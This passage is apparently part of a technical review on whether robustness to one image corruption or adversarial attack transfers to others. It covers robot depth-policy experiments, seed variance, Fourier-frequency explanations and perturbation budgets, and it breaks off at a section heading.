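Raw success is a poor measure of transfer because it includes what a policy trained on clean images can already do. The policy trained on flying pixels succeeded in 46.9% of runs with vines and 13.4% with Perlin dropout, but the policy trained on clean images succeeded in 38.1% and 4.4%. Training on flying pixels therefore improved success by nearly the same amount in both cases, 8.8 points with vines and 9.0 with Perlin dropout.

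The normalised scores for the twelve pairs are:

| Trained on | Flying pixels | Gaussian | Perlin | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying pixels | – | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.73 | – | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Perlin dropout | 0.34 | 0.71 | – | 0.07 |
| Vine occlusion | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.01 | – |

For example, the score from Gaussian noise to flying pixels is (66.3 − 9.3)/(87.0 − 9.3) = 0.73. The score in the reverse direction is 0.95, so a policy trained on flying pixels handled Gaussian noise almost as well as a policy trained on Gaussian noise. Kirdwichai and colleagues point out that both corruptions disturb depth values across the whole image.

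Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Training on Perlin dropout provided 0.71 of the available gain on Gaussian noise, but training on Gaussian noise provided only 0.20 of the available gain on Perlin dropout. The overlapping score for this pair would be 0.54, which describes neither direction well. It is also higher than the plain average of 0.71 and 0.20 because the score divides by clean accuracy. Perlin training lowered success on clean images from 85.9% to 77.9%, so dividing by clean accuracy makes the policy's 72.1% under Gaussian noise look closer to perfect than it is. A model can improve on such a ratio by getting worse on clean images. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), a follow-up by the same three researchers, gives a related warning that drops in accuracy are comparable only between models with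 similar clean accuracy.

Training on vine occlusion lowered success under Gaussian noise by 12 points, but the overlapping score for that pair would be zero, the same as if training had had no effect. Under flying pixels, success fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, a loss of four-fifths of the successful runs. The normalised score was only −0.10, and it could not have gone below −0.12 because so few runs succeeded to begin with. Negative scores should therefore be reported with the raw figures. The score of −0.01 for Perlin dropout probably doesn't indicate harm, since the confidence intervals overlap and the vine-trained policy reached a slightly larger share of the checkpoints than the one trained on clean images.

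### Why a matched reference is not a ceiling

The grid was a baseline for the researchers' own policy, also called REDACT. The policy divides each depth image into 24 cells and has every cell predict the network's summary of the whole image. It drops cells whose predictions are unusually far from the others' before the robot acts. The thresholds for dropping cells come from clean images alone, so the method needs no examples of corruption.

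Without any augmentation of its depth images, REDACT had a mean success rate of 74% over the four corruptions. The augmented ConvNets averaged 37% on corruptions they had not trained on. This difference doesn't measure transfer, because the 74% is an average of four untransformed references. The ConvNet averaged 22% without augmentation, so training on a different corruption added 15 points, while changing the policy's design added 52. Most of those 52 points came from the image-processing network. When the researchers put the ConvNet into REDACT and kept the rest, the average fell to 39%.

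REDACT succeeded in 91.2% of runs with flying pixels, above the 87.0% of the ConvNet trained on flying pixels. Those two confidence intervals overlap, but under Gaussian noise the lead is clearer, at 93.0% against 86.3%. A matched reference is therefore no true ceiling. It is what one model achieved with one training recipe, and a better model may beat it with no relevant training. The same model can beat it too, in which case the normalised score exceeds 1. (The ConvNet did better on clean images after training on flying pixels than after training on clean images, though those intervals also overlap slightly.)

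A weak matched reference also makes transfer look better. The ConvNet trained on Perlin dropout succeeded in only 69.2% of Perlin runs, so another ConvNet could score 1 and still fail in about three in ten runs. REDACT reached 95.0% with the same kind of training. One remedy is to compare with the best known model instead. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for defences against several kinds of adversarial attack, uses such a ratio. This measures the quality of a defence more fairly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training family.

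The normalised score also becomes unreliable when a model is already robust, because the denominator is small. If training REDACT on Gaussian noise raised its success from 93% to 95%, a one-percentage-point error in the numerator would change the score by 0.5. The plain difference is more informative here.

Transfer depends on the model as well as the two corruptions. Training on Perlin dropout raised the ConvNet's success under flying pixels by 26.3 points but lowered REDACT's by 15.9. Training on vines lowered the ConvNet's success under flying pixels but raised REDACT's by 2.8 points. The grid above is therefore not a model-independent measure of how similar the corruptions are.

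The team also tested REDACT on a real robot, against two other policies trained without depth augmentation. On plain hurdles, REDACT succeeded in all five runs, and the other two policies succeeded in five and four. When the researchers stood pillars beside the hurdles, REDACT again succeeded in all five runs, while the other policies failed every time, often by walking into the pillars. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, even with so few runs. In a forest, REDACT crossed logs in seven of ten attempts at each of two sites. With ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 90%. The team did not run the other policies there because they might have damaged the robot, so the forest trials show that REDACT can work outdoors but not that it works better than the others.

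### Chance in the test set and in training

Two kinds of chance affect every number in these grids. The test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. Training is also partly random, with choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples typically set by a number called the seed.

Sampling error is easier to estimate. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a study of MNIST, uses the standard formula, in which the 95% margin for an error rate v on n images is about 2√(v(1 − v)/n). If MNIST-DIL has 10,000 test images at each setting, as MNIST does, the margin on eroded digits is about 0.65 points for both the split network's accuracy of 0.880 and the plain network's 0.872. The difference between them is 0.8 points, slightly less than its margin of about 0.9. At kernel 4, where the accuracies were 0.606 and 0.534, the difference is 7.2 points,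 with a margin of 1.4.

This calculation treats the two networks as if they had been tested on different digits, but they were tested on the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students' exam marks, where a ten-point lead means more if both sat the same exam, since neither could have had easier questions. For the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the error from the differences on individual test items wherever possible.

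The paired test that Yadav and Bottou describe uses only the digits that exactly one network misclassified. The difference in the number of mistakes, divided by the square root of the number of such digits, should be at least about 1.7. For the eroded digits, the difference is 80 mistakes. If the networks' mistakes were unrelated, about 2,170 digits would count and the ratio would be borderline, at 1.7. If the networks often misclassified the same digits and only 800 counted, the ratio would be 2.8. So with the individual predictions, which the published tables don't include, one could probably rule out sampling error even for the smaller gap.

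Seeds are the bigger worry, because they can matter much more on a test family than on ordinary test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on clean ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, where the mean accuracy was 19.7%. The copies' clean accuracy poorly predicted which would do well on the corrupted images.

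A larger test set does little to reduce the variation between training seeds. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six seeds. The error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on speech like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. They also measured how unequal the error rates were between accents. Enlarging the test set for this measure from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made its sampling interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the spread between seeds.

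Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, combine the two kinds of chance by adding their variances:

```
SE² = SE²(sampling) + δA² + δB²
```

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between models A and B, and δ is each model's standard deviation across seeds. The value of δ for the 2018 digit networks is unknown, but other studies suggest a range. Jaiswal and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 0.002 for the group's later networks on MNIST-DIL. Sanchez and colleagues take 0.01 as typical of medical imaging, and the standard deviation for the pixelated photographs was 0.024. The table shows each difference divided by its standard error, calculated without pairing. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

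| Assumed δ | 0.880 against 0.872 | 0.606 against 0.534 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.024 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The split network's lead at kernel 4 still holds under the most pessimistic assumption, but barely. Its lead on eroded digits is doubtful at every value of δ, and at δ = 0.01 no number of test images would be enough to establish it.

The intervals in the robot study also leave out variation between training runs. Kirdwichai and colleagues calculated them by testing fixed policies with five seeds, so they cover only variation between simulated test runs. Large effects, such as the 0.95 from flying pixels to Gaussian noise, would probably remain after retraining. The scores of 0.07 for vines could come from variation between test runs alone, and the finding that vine training does harm needs checking with a few more trained policies before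 anyone relies on it.

### Averages and the worst family

Papers often summarise a grid by averaging over the test families, which can make a mostly harmful result look like an improvement. The ConvNet trained on vines averaged 28.4% over the four corruptions, up from 22.3% without augmentation, but the whole increase came from vines. Leaving the training family out of the average corrects this. The ConvNet got worse on each of the other three corruptions, and its average success on them fell from 17.0% to 10.2%.

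Even without that mistake, an average can hide a failure. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to adversarial attacks, on several kinds of attack. Their average accuracy across the kinds was 11.2 points higher than their accuracy in the worst case. Among the ConvNets, the one trained on flying pixels had the best average over all four corruptions, at 57.8%, but it succeeded in only 13.4% of runs with Perlin dropout. The one trained on Perlin dropout averaged 54.6% and never fell below 35.6%, which is a good reason to prefer it for a robot that will face unknown conditions.

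An average also depends on which families are in the test. Flying pixels and Gaussian noise are nearly interchangeable for the ConvNet, so an equal average over the four corruptions counts pixel noise twice. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robots that follow instructions, gives equal weight to each type of perturbation but warns that the overall score summarises only that mixture. A robot with a slow network connection may need a different weighting from one that works in poor light. If the frequency of each condition is known, an average weighted by those frequencies is the right summary.

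The worst family's score is more useful when the frequencies are unknown, when one kind of failure would be especially harmful, or when an opponent can choose the transformation. However, the lowest of many noisy results tends to be too low by chance, and one family at an extreme severity can determine the whole score. The worst family can also depend on whether success or transfer is measured. For the ConvNet trained on Perlin dropout, success on unseen corruptions was lowest with flying pixels, at 35.6%, but transfer was lowest to vines, at 0.07. The lowest success matters for deciding whether to use the robot, and the lowest transfer for deciding which corruption to add to its training.

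## Does training on one image corruption protect against others, and why?

Training on one corruption often protects against others if the corruptions are related and the training noise is moderate. A photograph classifier trained with suitable noise also gets better at recognising blurred and pixelated photographs, but it gains little or nothing under fog and low contrast, and may get worse. Earlier experiments found almost no transfer, even between two kinds of noise. Much of the disagreement comes from how strong the noise was and how the networks were trained.

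### Two similar kinds of noise

The best-known negative result comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They sorted about a fifth of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. They then trained twenty networks on these images, starting from random weights. All were versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that several later studies also used.

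Nine of the networks each trained on a single kind of image, either ordinary colour photographs, greyscale photographs, or images with one of seven distortions. Another nine each trained on uniform noise together with one kind of image, and two each trained on everything except one kind of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the networks, with both kinds of noise at intermediate strength.

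| Trained on | Ordinary colour photographs | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 96.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise and colour photographs | 97.9 | 84.6 | 6.2 |
| Everything except uniform noise | 95.5 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| Everything except salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9 | 71.5 | 13.6 |

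The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise correctly classified only 10.2% of images with uniform noise, and the reverse test gave 6.2%. The table contains both references needed for the normalised score from the previous section, which is 0.05 from salt-and-pepper to uniform noise and 0.00 in the other direction. Training on many distortions at once hardly helped, with scores of 0.06 and 0.10 on the two kinds of noise when each was left out of training.

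A difference in strength doesn't explain this. Uniform noise at the tested level has a standard deviation of about 0.20, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Turning 20% of pixels black or white gives about 0.22. Both kinds of noise also change each pixel independently of its neighbours.

The first column of results shows that the networks trained on noise alone could barely recognise an ordinary photograph. Before adding noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted each picture to grey and cut its contrast to 30%, so these networks never saw a normal picture. Their failures on other distortions may therefore have little to do with noise. The network trained on both uniform noise and colour photographs did see normal pictures, but it still performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

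That network also did much better on low-contrast images, but not necessarily because training on noise protects against low contrast. On images with only 5% of their original contrast, its accuracy was 46.3%, against 13.1% for the network trained on colour photographs alone. Its noisy training images already had reduced contrast, so it had trained on a milder version of the test. It also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, which the researchers thought might account for much of the improvement in this group of networks.

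Training on rotation, as in the digit experiment, transferred no better. It raised accuracy on photographs turned by 90 degrees from 36.5% to 89.0%, but left accuracy under uniform noise at 6.0%. The network trained on rotation got less than 10% right both on pictures with their fine detail blurred away and on pictures with little but fine detail left, while the network trained on colour photographs got around 20% right on each.

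### How people did on the same pictures

People correctly classified 45.6% of the images with uniform noise, compared with 6.2% for the network trained on colour photographs and 80.3% for the network trained on the noise itself. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks can master any distortion they train on but lack the human ability to cope with a new one.

The comparison between people and networks is fair in some ways. Both chose from the same 16 classes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned image that interrupts further visual processing, to make their viewing more like that of the networks, which process a picture in a single pass.

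The comparison doesn't hold experience constant. The people had spent their lives seeing things through rain, dirt and poor light. Each also did 1,280 trials in the noise experiment and saw their average score after each block, so they could have improved with practice. The noise experiment also tested only five people.

There are no human data for salt-and-pepper noise. The researchers expected people to do about equally well on both kinds of noise, based on informal comparisons. That's plausible, since the two look much alike, but nobody in the study measured how well a person used to one kind handles the other. The claim that people can transfer between them where networks fail is therefore inferred from how similar the two kinds of noise look.

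### Noise training that did transfer

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a much better result from an equally simple method in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They continued training a ResNet-50 that had already been trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and leaving the rest clean. In Gaussian noise, small changes to a pixel are more likely than large ones.

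They tested it on ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each. With 1,000 classes, random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Part of that rise is not transfer, because the 15 corruptions include Gaussian noise and two other types of noise. Without those three, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The averages below, calculated from the rounded results for each corruption, show where the improvement came from.

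| Group of corruptions | Before noise training | After noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse) | 27% | 58% |
| Blur (defocus, glass, motion, zoom) | 35% | 43% |
| Weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) | 46% | 48% |
| Digital (contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG) | 46% | 52% |

Results varied widely within these groups. Accuracy rose by 10 points on pixelated images and 11 on images seen through frosted glass, didn't change for brightness or low contrast, and fell by 2 points for fog. Accuracy on impulse noise, the benchmark's version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57% after training on Gaussian noise alone, which directly contradicts the 2018 result.

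### Why the two studies disagree

The first explanation Rusak and colleagues give is that the 2018 study used much stronger noise. A rough calculation supports this. At 30% contrast, a picture's pixel values run only from 0.35 to 0.65, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 is about as disruptive as noise of 0.67 at full contrast. The two highest noise levels in the 2018 training were equivalent to about 1.2 and 1.7 at full contrast. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is 0.38, and the level that worked best for Rusak and colleagues was around 0.5.

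A test with very strong noise can also miss a small amount of transfer, because a network that has improved slightly may still perform at chance when the noise hides nearly everything. On ImageNet-C, the original network still classified 24% of the images with impulse noise correctly, which left room to measure improvement.

Pretraining also seems to matter. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a network with noise from scratch, for 120 passes through the data, than when they started from a trained one. A network that can already recognise objects may only need to adjust its features, while one that sees heavy noise from the beginning may learn features specific to that noise. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

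Clean training images are unlikely to explain the noise results, because the 2018 networks that were trained on many clean colour photographs as well as noisy images still failed on the other kind of noise.

The choice of test corruptions also affects the overall result. For the same network, noise training would seem useless or slightly harmful if ImageNet-C contained only brightness, contrast and fog, but would look like a general remedy if it contained only blur and pixelation. Rusak and colleagues also chose the noise level of 0.5 because it did best on ImageNet-C, so the test corruptions influenced the training. A version that drew its noise from the benchmark's five Gaussian levels gained 2.9 points outside the noise group, instead of 4.8, so careless tuning could have hidden a good part of the effect.

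### Training on other corruptions

Networks can also be trained on corruptions other than noise. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, trained several ResNet-50s, each on one corruption or a small set of corruptions from ImageNet-C, and tested them on the rest. They randomly picked one corruption from the set and a severity for each training image. Robustness sometimes transferred to other corruptions, but overall the networks were robust only to the corruptions they had trained on.

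This result agrees more with the 2018 study than with Rusak and colleagues. As in the 2018 study, Taori and colleagues trained from scratch, and they did so for the same 120 passes that had given Rusak and colleagues worse results. Their finding is good evidence that ordinary training on a corruption doesn't produce general robustness, but weaker evidence about what carefully tuned training could do.

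Training on distortions that move pixels may protect against more kinds of corruption than training on noise. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared several such distortions, including elastic distortion, which stretches small areas of a picture, and wave distortion, which shifts parts of it back and forth. They trained classifiers first on clean images, then on clean and distorted images together.

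Each distortion was adjusted until it lowered a standard network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so that severities were comparable across families. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the wave distortion had to change the pixels about fifty times as much as Gaussian noise, measured by mean squared error, to lower accuracy by the same amount. At equal pixel change, noise would have looked far more harmful than the wave distortion.

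On the two datasets with broad classes, such as animals and vehicles, training on waves recovered more of the loss from unseen distortions than training on Gaussian noise. On three of the four datasets with finer distinctions, such as species of bird, training on Gaussian noise didn't generalise to the other distortions. Training on elastic distortions generalised fairly well, but on three datasets it didn't help with Gaussian noise.

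Gulshad and Smeulders trained a CIFAR-10 network on elastic distortion, occlusion, Gaussian noise and loss of colour, all applied to the same images, then tested it on distortions left out of training. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.2 points to 5.1 on waves and from 10.5 points to 3.6 on blur. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.6 points, so a little of this recovery came from having a better classifier.

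The ranking of waves above noise is less certain than these results. Gulshad and Smeulders deliberately didn't tune their noise, and Rusak and colleagues had found that noise strength was crucial. Each result also comes from a single trained network. The experiments show that noise has no special status as a training corruption, but a better noise level might have reversed the ranking.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

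The main explanation for this uneven transfer involves spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image. The Fourier transform separates any image into a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, where brightness changes slowly across the whole picture, to high frequencies, where it changes from one pixel to the next.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured which frequencies each corruption changes. If x is an image, C(x) is its corrupted version and H keeps only the high frequencies, then the high-frequency share of the corruption is

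```
‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²
```

Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which make up the broad patterns in an image. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph does. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect fine detail, by removing it. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the broad patterns.

A network can use both broad patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures with most of the frequencies removed. Accuracy was still above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% when only very high frequencies were left and people could see almost nothing. Noise ruins the fine detail, so a network trained on noise learns to rely on the broad patterns. This helps against other corruptions that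 damage fine detail, but hurts against those that damage broad patterns.

A row of four pixels, x1 to x4 from left to right, is enough to show the effect. S = x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 measures the broad pattern, and F = x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 measures the fine detail. Objects A and B differ in both S and F.

```
                        x1  x2  x3  x4      S    F
object A                 9   7   3   1     12    4
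object B                 1   3   7   9    −12   −4
A with fine noise        7   9   1   3     12   −4
A with patchy fog        5   3   7   5     −4    4
```

A classifier could answer A whenever S is positive, or whenever F is positive, and both rules work on clean pictures. The fine noise adds −2, 2, −2, 2 to the pixels, which reverses the sign of F but leaves S unchanged, so a classifier trained with this noise learns to use S. The fog adds −4, −4, 4, 4, which reverses the sign of S but leaves F unchanged. The classifier trained on noise therefore wrongly answers B, while one that still used F would be right.

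### Testing the explanation

Real networks follow this pattern. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four ResNet-50s that Yin and colleagues trained on ImageNet. The second was trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The third and fourth were trained without added noise, but a filter removed either the finest detail or the broadest patterns from every image before the network received it.

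| Test images | Ordinary network | Trained on noise | Fine detail removed | Broad patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Frosted glass | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Low contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

The filters are the best evidence for the explanation, because they change which frequencies a network can use without showing it any corruption. Removing fine detail reproduced the pattern of noise training, with gains on noise, glass and pixelation and losses under fog and low contrast. Removing the broadest patterns did the opposite on all five corruptions. (The second result didn't fully carry over to CIFAR-10, where that filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, though it did more damage on the high-frequency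 ones.)

Yin and colleagues also tested the networks on noise confined to a narrow range of frequencies. On noise with only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the one trained on Gaussian noise, but the noise-trained network did far better on high-frequency noise.

Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes calculated to make the current model fail, has a similar effect and can be much more damaging. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained this way. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on pixelated images (53% versus 45%), but far less accurate under fog (6% versus 46%) and at low contrast (8% versus 39%). It was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, which accounts for only part of those losses.

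The harm from Gaussian noise is less inevitable. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, noise training cost 10 points under fog and 9 at low contrast. In the one by Rusak and colleagues, it cost 2 points and nothing. Yin and colleagues added noise to all the training images, while Rusak and colleagues left half of them clean and started from a trained network. A network that still sees clean images has a reason to keep using fine detail when it is there, so mixing in clean images may avoid most of the cost. (The baseline accuracies also differ, partly because Rusak and colleagues used the benchmark's JPEG-compressed files and Yin and colleagues didn't.)

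Networks also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity from the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on a model's output. They found that it depended on the model's dataset, training method and architecture. Predicting transfer between two corruptions therefore requires knowing which frequencies the model is sensitive to, as well as the frequency content of the corruptions.

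### What frequency leaves unexplained

The frequency explanation failed its most direct test. If transfer depends on frequency, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues made such noise for CIFAR-10, matching the typical strength of fog at every frequency. Training on it lowered accuracy at all five severities of fog, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the harshest, although the network did become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

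Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail (high frequencies) and lose little accuracy, but that it needs broad patterns (low frequencies) because they hold most of a photograph's content. This may be right, and it fits their finding that accuracy falls much faster when low frequencies are removed. But it limits the explanation to corruptions of fine detail, where the explanation already worked.

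A second reason is that an image's appearance depends on how its waves line up as well as on the strength of each frequency. Geirhos and colleagues tested a distortion that shifts the waves at random but leaves their strengths practically unchanged. At a medium setting, it reduced the accuracy of their colour-trained network to 23.3%. Noise can therefore match fog in the strength of each frequency and still have quite different shapes.

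The small-scale structure of the training noise also seems to matter. Rusak and colleagues trained some networks against a noise generator that learns to produce whatever noise confuses the classifier most. Accuracy on snow was 36% when the generator treated every pixel separately, and 39% when neighbouring pixels could vary together, which made the noise form small flecks. They attribute the difference to the flecks' visual similarity to snow, but a difference of three percentage points, with one network for each kind of noise, is weak evidence.

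Low contrast is hard to explain by frequency because reducing contrast weakens every frequency equally. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are mostly low-frequency. Halving the contrast of object A in the example above gives 7, 6, 4, 3, so S falls from 12 to 6 and F from 4 to 2. Neither changes sign, and a classifier using S is still right. Perhaps signal strength matters here instead of frequency, because a network trained on noise learns to treat small differences in brightness as noise, and low contrast makes all the differences small.

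The failure to transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise doesn't fit this explanation either. Both kinds of noise change pixels independently, so they are spread almost evenly across frequencies, and a network that had learned to ignore fine detail should have handled both. The 2018 networks must have learned something more specific to the values of the noisy pixels.

Some individual corruptions don't fit the frequency explanation either. On CIFAR-10, training on Gaussian noise lowered accuracy under motion blur from 81% to 77%, even though blur mainly affects fine detail. On ImageNet, removing fine detail lowered accuracy on JPEG-compressed images by 9 points, while noise training raised it by 4. Frequency helps explain why noise training improves accuracy under pixelation and can reduce it under fog, but robustness doesn't always transfer between corruptions with similar frequency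 content.

### Leaving out one corruption at a time

If training on one corruption protects only against some others, an obvious remedy is to train on many. In a leave-one-family-out test on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the available corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. They did this for 13 corruptions, at matching severities. The networks were more accurate on the left-out corruption than an ordinary network in 12 of the 13 cases, and the average gain over all 13 was 15.5 points.

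These gains seem to contradict the 2018 result, in which training on everything except one kind of noise left accuracy near chance, but most of them can be explained by similar corruptions that remained in the training set. When impulse noise was left out, accuracy on it rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, but the training set still included shot noise and speckle noise. When Gaussian blur was left out, accuracy on it rose from 72.7% to 94.5%, with defocus, glass and zoom blur still in the training set.

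Corruptions without such close relatives benefited much less. Accuracy under fog rose from 90.0% to 90.6%, and accuracy under changed brightness fell from 94.9% to 94.1%. These starting points left less room for improvement than 54.3% did, but the model still got about one foggy image in ten wrong, and training on the other corruptions removed few of these errors. Accuracy under low contrast improved by an intermediate amount, from 82.3% to 90.2%.

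Even so, training on the other corruptions avoided the drops in accuracy caused by training on Gaussian noise alone, which had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 72% under fog and from 82% to 57% at low contrast. Yin and colleagues expected something like this, because no single kind of information is always reliable in a varied training set. They also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that other researchers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. After they removed its brightness and contrast changes, it raised average accuracy on the corruptions from 77% to 86%, with improvements on fog and all but one of the others. How much its remaining transformations differ from the test corruptions is discussed later.

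### Results from 2026

In the recent robot experiment described in the previous section, training on flying pixels also helped with Gaussian noise. Flying pixels are much like salt-and-pepper noise, so the 2018 failure to transfer between kinds of noise is not a general property of neural networks.

Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, trained models to recognise emotions from the pictures and sound in short clips of actors speaking. They corrupted half of the training examples by masking, which sets a random share of the input to zero, and then tested the models on Gaussian noise, which was absent from training. Their model, GIML, estimates how badly each input is damaged and gives the worse one less weight. They compared it with two earlier methods, TMDC and T2DR. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing among the six emotions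 would give about 17%.

| Noise variance (sound, video) | TMDC | T2DR | GIML |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| 2, 2 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 54.1 |
| 2, 5 | 45.8 | 14.1 | 61.8 |
| 5, 2 | 26.9 | 16.4 | 36.4 |

GIML was the most accurate throughout, and its accuracy dropped less than the others'. With equal noise in sound and video, it fell by 20 points, compared with 29 for TMDC and 32 for T2DR. T2DR did no better than guessing in the two harshest settings. Some of GIML's lead under noise comes from already being 6 to 7 points more accurate on clean clips.

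New severities of masking were easy by comparison. When Meng and Wei trained GIML on masking rates of 20, 40 and 60% and tested it with half of both inputs masked, accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 67.8% when training covered the full range of rates. The two drops are not on the same scale, but the contrast fits the distinction between a new severity and a new family.

The amount of accuracy GIML lost to noise also depended on the input. With video alone, noise barely changed its accuracy, which went from 61.8% to 62.4%. With sound alone, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 26.4%. On a second dataset, of everyday actions, noise reduced accuracy with either input. So even for a single model, whether masking protects against noise depends on the input and the dataset.

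Some of these numbers need checking. Strangely, GIML and TMDC both did better when the noise in the video increased from 2 to 5, and Meng and Wei don't explain why. They also report two accuracies, 34.9% and 45.2%, for what appears to be the same test of GIML on noisy sound in the second dataset.

A larger problem is that all three methods used masking in training. As in the 2018 digit experiment, there is no model trained on untransformed images to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether masking helped any of them.

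## Does defence against one kind of adversarial attack protect against another?

Adversarial training against one kind of attack usually gives some protection against others, but much less than training against those attacks directly. It can also remove protection that a model already had. The apparent transfer depends heavily on how strong the attacks are, so the same model can show nearly complete transfer when tested at one strength and almost none at another.

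### Searching for the worst case

A corruption test adds random noise or fog to a photograph and checks the model's answer once. An adversarial test searches a set of allowed changes for one that makes the answer wrong. If S(x) is the set of all allowed versions of an image x, a model f gets credit for x only if it gives the correct answer y on every version:

```
accuracy = average over images of [ min over x′ in S(x) of 1(f(x′) = y) ]
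```

The term 1(…) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single failure anywhere in the set makes the image count as wrong.

No attack can check every allowed change. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random allowed change and calculates which adjustment to the pixels would most increase the model's error. It takes a small step in that direction, returns to the nearest allowed change if the step went outside the limits, and repeats the process many times. A better search might find failures that this one misses, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

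Whether a transformation is random or optimised against the classifier makes a large difference. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built an attack that optimises simulated snowfall. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than those in heavy random snow but exposed more of the classifier's weaknesses. A later version of the paper (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2023) compared random and optimised versions of many such attacks. Models that did well on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of random corruptions, tended to do well on the random versions, but results on the optimised versions were more like those for standard adversarial attacks. A model that copes with random snow may therefore still fail under adversarial snow, although both belong to the same transformation family.

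### What an attack may change

Researchers call the severity of an attack its perturbation budget, written ε. The three most common kinds of budget measure the size of a change in different ways. An L∞ budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an L1 budget limits the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. Two changes to a row of four pixels show the difference:

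```
change            L∞    L2    L1
2, 2, 2, 2         2     4     8
8, 0, 0, 0         8     8     8
```

Both changes fit an L1 budget of 8, but only the even one fits an L∞ budget of 2. An L∞ attack can change every pixel slightly, while an L1 attack can change a few pixels by a large amount. L2 falls between the two.

The budgets also have very different scales, so setting ε to the same number for two kinds of attack would be meaningless. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. Raising each by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, gives an L∞ size of 1, an L2 size of 388 and an L1 size of 150,528.

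### A grid of 32 attacks

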